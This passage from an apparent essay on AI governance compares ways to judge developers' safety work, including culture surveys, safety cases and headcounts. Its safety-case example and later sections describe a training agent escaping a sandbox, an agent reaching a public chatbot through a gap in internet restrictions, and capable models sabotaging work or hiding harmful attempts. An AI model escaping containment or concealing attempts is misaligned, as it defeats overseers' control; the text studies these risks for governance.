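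This is why assessors report results by team, or at least by type of work. In *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities*, Antariksawan et al. (2018) compared survey results across three groups of staff. They concluded that researchers and administrative staff in particular needed to hear more about nuclear security, which they could not have learned from a single average.

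Reporting results by team makes them noisier, because the averages of small groups vary more by chance. If individual answers typically differ from the company average by about one point, the average of a random group of 20 will typically differ from it by about 0.2. Among 25 such teams at a company that averages 4.2, the lowest would be expected to score about 3.8 even if there were no real differences between teams. A board should therefore not investigate every team that scores 3.8, though a score of 2.1 is far too low to be due to chance.

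Assessors can seldom learn from survey scores why a team is unhappy, so they also talk to people and watch them work. An interviewer can ask the evaluation team about the last time somebody opposed a release. An observer at a launch meeting can see whether anyone asks the evaluators a question, and what happens when the evaluators disagree with a product manager. A document reviewer can follow one warning from the first report to the final decision. The NRC's inspectors similarly combine interviews, structured observation, documents and case studies.

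These methods can reveal problems that a survey would miss. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer said some colleagues might withhold details from a safety team because they did not consider its members "technical enough". Those colleagues could truthfully say in a survey that they felt free to speak up. A consultant in the same study complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer employees. A reviewer who read only the documents might find those analyses complete and well written.

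### Self-assessment and independent assessment

An organisation can assess its own safety culture. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) treats self-assessment as a chance to learn and advises against using it to look for faults. The method combines document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups, and involves people at every level of the organisation.

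At an AI developer, the chief executive might begin by telling staff why the company is assessing its risk culture and promising that no one will suffer for an honest answer. A group drawn from research, product, security and safety teams would then gather the evidence, ideally with help from someone trained in interviewing. The group should describe the culture before judging it. For example, it might report that "people here think that only a senior researcher can stop a launch" and ask staff whether they recognise this description. It would then compare the description with what the company wants, such as a culture in which anyone can stop a launch. Finally, the group would show staff the findings, agree on changes with the managers responsible and repeat the exercise a year or two later to see whether anything had improved.

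In an independent assessment, outsiders choose what to examine and write the conclusions. The IAEA's Safety Culture Assessment Review Team conducts such assessments using the agency's safety standards. Wasil and colleagues describe another type of IAEA mission, in which international experts visit a plant, watch its procedures, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's past decisions. They look at areas such as leadership, training, risk reporting and safety resources.

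Assessments by insiders and outsiders both have weaknesses. Insiders know which meeting really decides a launch, while an outsider may spend a week finding out. But insiders find it hard to notice habits they share. Caroline Pike, who advises on nuclear safety culture at the IAEA, told World Nuclear News that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously". Insiders also have careers to protect. Staff may tell a visitor what they would never tell someone who works with their manager, or they may defend one another if they think the visitor can shut the plant.

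The purpose of an assessment also affects the answers. If a self-assessment exists to help a team improve, its members have some reason to be frank. If the board ties managers' bonuses to the score, those managers have a reason to press their teams for good scores. A developer could therefore use self-assessments for internal improvement and outside assessors when a board or regulator needs to judge its risk culture. This does not establish whether either kind of assessment finds danger before an accident.

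### Proposals for AI developers

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a developer of high-risk AI might have to provide evidence of its safety culture, or score high enough in an independent assessment, as part of its safety case. A poor result could then count against the developer's case for going ahead with a model. The developer would also have a strong motive to coach its staff for the assessment. Nobody has yet established what score would be high enough.

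*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls for organisations responsible for AI to adopt a "just culture", an idea from aviation. In a just culture, staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, so that others learn from them, but the organisation still holds people accountable for their conduct. The paper also points to Boeing, whose culture led to unsafe design choices even though the aviation industry was known for its attention to safety. An industry's good reputation is therefore weak evidence of the safety culture at any one company in it.

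In their published commitments, developers say little about how they would measure risk culture, although the EU's Code of Practice now asks signatories to promote a healthy one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, 50 percent for risk culture, partly because its framework was the only one to mention employee surveys. The survey asks staff what they expect AI to be able to do in future, including how models will score on tests. That may help the company prepare for new abilities, but it would not show whether staff were afraid to report a danger. xAI also received 75 percent for speak-up culture because it promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but an assessor would still have to ask staff whether they trusted those promises.

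Reporting systems might improve culture. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share information about safety incidents and near misses with governments, other developers and independent experts. They expect this to strengthen safety culture across the industry. Incident reports would also give assessors a record to compare with survey answers. If staff say they report everything but the company has logged only two near misses in a year, assessors would have reason to check both the survey answers and the log.

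Kroll and colleagues are more cautious about what any such measure can do. They warn companies against treating culture as an operating system that managers can install. In their account, culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot prevails depends on whether the airline decided in advance to accept the consequences. Similarly, experiments have found that appointed devil's advocates have limited effects when colleagues regard their dissent as a formality. An official critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

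The Challenger disaster is a good reason to measure more than whether people feel free to speak. Several engineers warned against launching in the cold, so a survey might have found that they felt able to object, but the launch went ahead anyway. An assessor at an AI developer could take the last ten serious objections to a release and record how many changed the plan, who decided and how long the decision took. It would be strange if all ten changed the plan, since some objections are mistaken, but if none did, the developer would need a very good explanation.

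### Is AI too different from nuclear power?

Nuclear operators know a great deal about how a reactor can fail, and they have had decades to turn that knowledge into procedures. AI developers disagree about which dangers are real, and their systems change every few months. A culture survey designed for a nuclear power station might therefore measure how closely an AI developer's staff follow rules that are not yet reliable.

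Manheim takes this objection seriously, noting that a safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, and that people pay more attention to dangers they meet often or might suffer from themselves. Pilots, for example, share the danger with their passengers, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or mainly affect other people. Airlines and hospitals also reinforce their safety culture with checklists and drills for present dangers, but these methods do not suit most AI risks. Instead of a safety culture, many AI developers have inherited the openness of universities and the haste of start-ups.

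Even people who want better safety culture disagree about the risks. Wasil and colleagues want developers to guard against AI that escapes human control and possibly causes human extinction. Kroll and colleagues reject this framing, which they think draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. If each group wrote a survey, they would probably disagree about what counts as a serious safety concern.

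Manheim replies that developers need other routines. They can look for future risks systematically, attack their own models to find weaknesses and let auditors examine the results. Repeating these exercises could build habits, as drills do elsewhere. Some dangers have also become much less remote since he wrote in 2023. For example, the urgent cases from Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents give its reviewers regular practice in deciding whether something odd is dangerous. Only the people who see the cases get this practice, so a company that wants the habit to spread would need to show the cases to the teams that train the models.

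Kroll and colleagues go further and deny that AI is exceptional. Large internet companies already run complicated, constantly changing software with a method called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is an error budget. A company that aims to keep a service running 99.9 percent of the time allows itself about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that budget, the team can stop launching new features until the service becomes more reliable. Executives may overrule the limit, but they have to explain why afterwards. Most of the dispute about launching therefore takes place before anyone has a launch to defend.

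The example shows that software companies can learn to slow down, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge its limits. An error budget allows a certain amount of failure each month, and a company can't set such an allowance for catastrophes. Error budgets also work because outages cost the company money. Where caution runs against a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure to be cautious has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

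The history of nuclear power also weakens the contrast. Chernobyl's operators did not fully understand the flaw in the reactor's control rods and had no sound procedure for dealing with it. In such conditions it matters even more whether people report what they do not understand and whether others respond. An assessor can measure that without first deciding which AI risk is the worst. Questions about following procedures transfer less well to AI. If a developer's test for dangerous abilities is poor, a team that runs it perfectly will score high for discipline and could still release a dangerous model. Until the tests improve, a developer would learn more by asking whether anyone has reported that they are poor and what happened to the report.

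## The case for judging results instead of effort

An evaluation team can be well staffed, with managers who welcome bad news, and still miss a dangerous ability because nobody knows how to test for it. People who want to judge developers by results conclude that neither spending nor attitudes show that a system is safe. They want the developer to demonstrate that the risk from a particular system is acceptable for a particular use, and they would treat the system as unsafe until then.

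Older industries relied on design rules before moving towards judging results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that the rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case has to support a claim about the outcome, such as "this system is safe enough", so it isn't sufficient to show that engineers followed a standard or used the latest tests.

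### A small safety case

Suppose a developer plans to train a model for six weeks with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. The tasks include writing software, so the model works as an agent inside a sandbox, a group of computers with no open connection to the outside world. The developer wants to show that the agent can't attack anyone else's systems.

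The claim is that the agent cannot send anything to the internet during this run. It covers one model on one set of computers for six weeks.

The argument has two premises. The sandbox's only connection leads to a cache of web pages that the developer saved beforehand, and the cache returns copies of these pages but never passes a request to the outside. If both premises are true, the agent has no way to get a message out.

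Engineers can gather evidence for the first step by inspecting the network settings and listing every connection. They can check the second by letting their strongest existing models spend two weeks trying to send a message through the cache. Suppose none succeeds.

This evidence supports the claim only if the agent is no better at escaping than the models that tried. That could easily be false, because the training is meant to make the model more capable. By the fifth week, the agent might find a flaw in the cache that no earlier model could. The developer could therefore repeat the attack every week with the latest copy of the model, and stop the run if a copy escapes. Buhl and colleagues include a similar precaution in their sketch of a case for a released model. They leave a margin for a year of better prompting and tools, and require a new case once improvements have used up that margin.

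Writing the argument down makes the weak assumption easier to find. "Our best models tried for two weeks and failed" sounds reassuring, and a director might not think to ask how those models compare with the one in training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published AI example for leaving out this part of the reasoning. The example placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two.

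### Whether the work is finished

Judging results means checking whether a developer has finished the work that the safety case requires, instead of measuring what percentage of its resources it gives to safety.

Suppose the safety case for a new model requires 40 evaluations, each of which takes one person two weeks. Ten evaluators would need eight weeks to complete them, so a company that has ten and wants to release the model in four weeks must find ten more or wait. If it releases the model with six evaluations unfinished, it has failed even if it gives 20 percent of its resources to safety, whereas a company that gives 5 percent and finishes all 40 has passed, as long as those were the right evaluations to run.

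OpenAI used a condition of this kind in August 2026. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

A board can track this work with four indicators. Only the last is strictly an outcome indicator, and the others show whether the developer has done the work that supports its case.

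| Indicator | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed before release | Required evaluations finished by the release date, divided by all required evaluations | 34 of 40, or 85% |
| Days allowed for testing | Days from when testers receive the final model to the release decision | 9 days |
| Age of unresolved safety findings | Days since someone first reported each problem that remains open | Oldest serious finding: 75 days |
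| Safeguards that failed a test | Safeguards that testers defeated, divided by safeguards tested | 3 of 20, or 15% |

The completion rate depends on who writes the list of required evaluations and when. If a manager removes the six unfinished evaluations the week before release, the rate rises from 85 to 100 percent. The developer should therefore fix the list before testing starts and explain any later change.

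A finished evaluation may also be a poor one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and taking the best answer. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. One team might let the model try once and another ten times, and both would record the evaluation as complete.

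Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Counting only missed deadlines would have penalised the company for testing more carefully. The number of days allowed for testing would have been more informative, although nine days may be enough for some evaluations but not others.

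An average age can make unresolved findings look better than they are. If ten open findings have an average age of 60 days and testers report ten new ones today, the average falls to 30 days, even though nobody has fixed anything. The age of the oldest serious finding is harder to distort, but it is still counted only from the day someone notices the problem. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier, so a list of open findings could not have included it before then. Developers should therefore also record how long each flaw existed before someone found it.

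The share of safeguards that fail depends on how hard the testers try. For example, a safeguard that fails against one attack in ten has about a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 independent attacks.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

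The documentation covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking its sandboxes with copies of models still in training. This would test the weak assumption in the example above. OpenAI also wants to keep records of what agents do that nobody can alter.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines give several people a chance to stop a run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

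The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by OpenAI's staff or customers. In November, however, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slowed releases.

These conditions concern completed work, and OpenAI discloses little about the resources behind it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends investing heavily in sandboxes, but OpenAI gives no amount. The leader of a training run still has a personal reason to ask for enough staff, because OpenAI makes that person directly responsible for the safety case and includes this responsibility in performance reviews.

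OpenAI has since proposed a similar condition for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the other evaluations missed those gains too, a model could become much more capable without reaching the limit. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced.

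### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that any developer whose models reach certain danger thresholds "make a strong argument" that those models will not cause catastrophe. If people rely heavily on a model that could plausibly sabotage their work, the argument might combine tests of the model's abilities, monitoring and restrictions on what it can change. Anthropic does not promise to meet all these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

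Anthropic does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the main threats, the evidence about each model and how well the safeguards work. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

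Such reports go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) used evidence up to 20 August and was finalised on 26 October, 67 days later. The current policy allows at most 30 days between the end of a report's coverage and its publication. The August 2026 report took all 30 days, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that its coverage ended before the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has to analyse a new public model separately if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

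In the August report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The labels don't show how far the estimate moved or whether another developer's "low" would mean the same thing. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, assuming it had not left out the worst.

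Outsiders can learn little about resources from the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but Anthropic sets no amount. The policy's list of required contents for Risk Reports does not include staff, budgets or compute. Anthropic can therefore meet the reporting requirements by describing how well a safeguard works, without disclosing how many people maintain it.

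The Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to a work plan. Anthropic hopes that publishing dated goals will help it find people and money for safety work that conflicts with commercial priorities. By January 2027, for example, it wants its own testers to be better at defeating its safeguards than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. If it reached this goal, a low number of failed safeguards would be more convincing evidence that the safeguards work. By July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

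Anthropic can change these public goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they are not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September because it had decided to use the resources for the list of security improvements, which it expected to bring larger benefits.

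That may have been sensible, but the roadmap gives no staff, budget or compute figures for either project, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic had found a better order for the work or had too few security engineers to do both. Anthropic's safety share might not have changed. A board that received both the missed date and the number of engineers on each project could ask much better questions about the delay.

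### Can anyone make a convincing case?

Judging results requires tests that can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and current tests often can't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it learned. If a board had been told before that internal use that 100 percent of planned evaluations were complete, the figure would have been accurate but of little help in judging whether the model was safe.

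In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, according to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based evaluations of this ability had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

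Supporters can reply that missing evidence should count against the developer, because a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. In February, Anthropic took a middle course. It decided that the model was below the threshold but still published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. A stricter reviewer could have treated the model as above the threshold.

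This reply becomes harder to apply as models improve. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems. Judging results does not settle how much proof a reviewer should demand. A reviewer who demanded strong proof might have to stop the development of these systems altogether, while a lenient one would approve them on weak arguments.

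Developers also write their own safety cases. People who have spent months on a model want to finish it, and they can collect the evidence that supports a decision they have already made. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to get the system approved. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases make developers reason worse, and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case should bring together evidence about risk throughout development. It compares AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made over years, not merely because the planes didn't crash in tests.

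OpenAI's written dissents and vetoes should help, but only senior managers hold vetoes, so outside auditors still matter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that developers will list the dangers they can think of and treat the list as complete. The cache example has this weakness, and in September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents did reach a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions.

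There is also little evidence from other industries that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, although they note that most practitioners consider the method effective. Such evidence is hard to collect when accidents are rare.

As with reactor accidents, a developer can't confirm that the worst harms are rare enough just by waiting to see how often they happen. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in 10 million. Confirming that with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. Mowshowitz would count a model's attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped the attempt. Developers could then count incidents before any harm occurred, but a capable model might hide its attempts until one succeeded.

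Supporters of a fixed share of resources for safety have good reason to keep counting inputs. A release checklist may leave out long-run research, and a board that tracks staffing would see a cut from 20 evaluators to ten as a warning before any tests were late.

Supporters of measuring culture can point out that a safety case is only as good as what people tell its writers. If an engineer knows that the cache sometimes forwards a request but says nothing, the case will look just as strong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises researchers who imply that evidence about organisational culture matters only for less capable systems. It suggests that safe organisations may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. OpenAI's written dissents also depend on culture, because an employee who expects harsh criticism to damage her career will probably soften it.

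## Can safety work be counted separately from capability work?

Suppose a developer employs 3,000 people, including 600 researchers, 90 of whom work on safety. Another 100 employees, who are not researchers, build safeguards for released models or protect the models from theft. A director who asks what share of staff work on safety could be told 3% (safety researchers as a share of all staff), about 6% (the same share with the other 100 employees included), or 15% (safety researchers as a share of all researchers).

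| Rule | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers as a share of all staff | 90 / 3,000 | 3% |
| Safety researchers, safeguards and security as a share of all staff | 190 / 3,000 | 6.3% |
| Safety researchers as a share of all researchers | 90 / 600 | 15% |

All three are correct, but they measure different things. The 15 percent describes how the company divides its research staff. The 3 percent also depends on how many salespeople and accountants the company employs, so hiring 1,000 more salespeople would lower it to 2.25 percent without any change in the company's research.

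Compute has the same problem. If safety gets 4 percent of research compute, and research uses a quarter of all compute, safety gets 1 percent of the total. The company could advertise 4 percent while a critic cites 1 percent, and both figures would be accurate.

A developer can solve this part of the problem by stating the total it used. Deciding which work counts as safety is much harder, and published estimates do so in very different ways.

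### Counting people

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The column is behind a paywall, so the exact figures here come from a commentary on it, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. According to Mentat, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The summary in Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives only "just a few hundred people", so the rough scale is better supported than the percentage.

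Mentat also points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a safety role. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff do different jobs. The average also hides large differences between companies. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three. If those figures are right and Olson used them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them.

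*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a much lower estimate for OpenAI of 15 full-time technical safety staff, compared with 30 at Google DeepMind and 604 in the whole field. Its author counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and estimated their size partly from research agendas and publications. The author acknowledged that leaving out people who work on safety only some of the time was a weakness. The estimates of 15 and about 200 for OpenAI differ mainly because of who was counting and what they counted. Hiring between the two estimates may explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a factor of 13.

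Broad definitions can overstate the amount of safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed one centre with 25 staff, but a reader who worked there noted that perhaps only a quarter of its work specifically concerned the governance of the most advanced AI.

An alternative is to ask the companies, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025. It asked them to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, count each person once under their main team, and distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. xAI reported three people on one team and one on another. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, said the information was confidential, and OpenAI said it had multiple teams but gave no number.

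In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 survey, only Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) gave a headcount, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but not their sizes. OpenAI's teams worked on subjects such as interpretability, dangerous capabilities and control.

The question was about teams focused mainly on technical safety research, and even the numerical answers don't fit it well. xAI's team of three did both long-term research and product safety, and its answer did not separate the two. Z.ai's ten or more people worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions, so a strict reader might count few or none of them.

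Counting people by their main team is simple, but it misses safety work done on other teams. In the example company, if the 510 researchers outside the safety teams spend an average of 5 percent of their time on safety, they contribute the equivalent of about 25 full-time people. Including their work raises safety's share of research effort from 15 to about 19 percent.

A team count is also easy to inflate. If the company puts 60 reliability engineers under its head of safety and calls them safety staff, the lowest figure in the table rises from 3 to 5 percent, although they do the same work as before. A director can check for this by asking how many people on the safety teams were hired from outside the company, how many switched to safety work from other jobs in the company, and how many changed only their department.

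Real transfers quickly make an outside count obsolete. Anthropic's transfers of more than 100 people in late 2026 would add over a quarter to Olson's total for four companies, if her definition covered everyone transferred.

### Counting publications

Outsiders can count a company's publications without its help. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

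The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who suggested that the teams behind products such as Claude Code might simply have become more vocal.

Rounding is a poor way to handle work with two purposes. Ten papers that each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety amount to four safety papers on average, but rounding counts none of them. Counting titles is also a poor measure of effort, because a short blog post and a year-long study each count as one.

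Readers raised more serious objections. Much of Anthropic's safety work appears only on a separate alignment site that Finke did not search, which could explain some of the apparent decline. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, and this lowers its safety share. Above all, companies keep secret most of their work on improving leading models, so nobody can calculate the share from what they publish.

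A hypothetical example shows how much secrecy could distort the apparent share of safety research. A company completes 1,000 research projects in a year, 50 of them about safety, and publishes 90 percent of its safety projects but only 10 percent of the rest. The public sees 45 safety papers and 95 others, so safety appears to be 32 percent of the company's research when it is really 5 percent. If the company then halves the rate at which it publishes other work, the apparent share rises to 49 percent, even though the actual share has not changed.

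The Future of Life Institute avoids part of this problem by counting safety publications without calculating a share. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused models, and excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations and the documents that accompany a model's release. Its 2026 figures go up to the end of May.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to May | Total |
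|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Anthropic's count of safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Finke found that safety's share of its publications fell. Both can be true if the company's other publications grew faster. A reader who saw only one of these measures could conclude that Anthropic was becoming more committed to safety or less, depending on which one it was.

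Paper counts are a reasonable guide to how much a company contributes to public knowledge about safety, but they don't measure effort well. A company may have good reasons to keep some safety research private. For example, publishing how a safeguard works could help people defeat it. A company can also raise its count by splitting one study into three papers.

### Counting job advertisements

Job advertisements show where a company intends to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, examined openings in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The share of openings in sales and related jobs had grown over the previous year from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

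They did not report a separate share for safety, and such a share would have depended heavily on the choice of denominator and on a few openings. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its total, so the company had about 700 openings, of which roughly 50 were in research. If ten of those 50 were for safety researchers, safety would make up 20 percent of research openings but about 1.4 percent of all openings. Three more safety openings would raise its share of research openings to about 25 percent.

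Job advertisements also show hiring plans rather than actual hires. Denain and Hutcheson note that one listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. A company could advertise a safety job for a year without filling it, or strengthen its safety teams through internal transfers that it never advertises. But the growth in sales jobs does matter when measuring safety staff as a share of total staff, since it would lower that share even if the research teams stayed the same.

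### Counting money and compute

A spending figure can combine salaries and chips. It can also include research that a company pays outsiders to do, which neither its headcount nor its own compute would show. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has committed 7.5 million dollars to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes between 5 and 15 million dollars a year.

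But a budget depends on prices that the company may choose. OpenAI and Anthropic give some outside researchers free use of their models, often worth about $1,000 per researcher at the public price. If a company did this for 1,000 researchers, it could report a million dollars of safety spending even if serving them cost much less. It could also count part of its office and legal costs as safety spending. An auditor would need to know what the company spent and whether it would have spent that money anyway.

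Compute is hard to divide between safety and capability work because machines can record which team ran each job, but someone still has to decide what the job was for. If 5 percent of the tasks in a training run teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and the rest teach it to write software, the company could count 5 percent of the run as safety work, none of it, or only the extra compute that the refusal tasks required. Each rule is defensible, and on a large run the choice could change the reported safety total by more than all the compute the safety team uses in a month.

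*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute across research activities. It describes this as relatively straightforward, but notes that someone still has to develop systems to classify the uses.

Efficiency gains can also lower the share of compute that a company uses for safety. If engineers find a way to run a misuse classifier on half the chips with no loss of accuracy, the share falls even though users are just as well protected. Wasting chips would raise it. Someone who receives a compute figure should therefore ask what the chips were used for as well as who used them.

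### Work that serves both purposes

All these methods assume that someone can recognise safety work. Tests of dangerous abilities are easy to recognise, but much of what companies have called safety research also makes their models more useful.

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams read the titles and abstracts of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best. The largest category, with 31 papers (39 percent), covered ways to improve the human feedback that companies use to train models.

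In the basic version of this training, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, and it makes chatbots less likely to offend or insult people. It also makes them more helpful, so a company that cared only about revenue would still want it.

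Interpretability was the next largest category, with 19 papers. A researcher who can see how a model represents a false statement might use this to detect deception, but might also learn why the model keeps failing at a certain kind of problem and fix it. Security work also has two purposes, because protecting a model from theft keeps a dangerous tool from thieves and a valuable product from competitors.

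Human feedback and interpretability together accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. Excluding both would cut the total to 30, so whether to include these two subjects affects the total more than any error in counting the rest. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

A company could try to separate safety work from capability work by asking whether it would do the work if the danger did not exist. Under this rule, most training on human feedback is product development, because customers would pay for it anyway. The rule would help show how committed a company is, since it counts what the company gives up for safety. Delaney and colleagues examined commercial incentives and found them weak for several subjects, including risks from interactions between AI systems, on which they found no papers. But outsiders can't easily check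 motives, and a project that makes models much safer should still count even if it turns out to be profitable.

Another approach, implicit in headcounts by team, is to count everything the safety team does as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) warns against "safety by association", the habit of labeling research as safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

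One could instead judge work by its effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that researchers who claim to improve safety should also measure whether their method makes models more capable in general. Suppose two methods each raise a model's safety score from 60 to 70. One leaves the model's mathematics and programming scores unchanged, while the other raises them too. The first is clearly safety work. The second may still be worth doing, but its overall effect on safety is less clear, because a more capable model can also do more harm.

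This is the most principled way to separate safety work from capability work, but it is awkward for budgeting because a board has to allocate staff before anyone knows what the staff will discover, and a failed experiment has no effect to measure. The result also depends on whether the safety score actually measures safety.

That is the main concern of Ren and colleagues. If a safety test mostly measures general capability, a developer can present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. A simple way to check is to rank several models by general capability, rank them again by the safety test and compare the rankings. One measure of their agreement is

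*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

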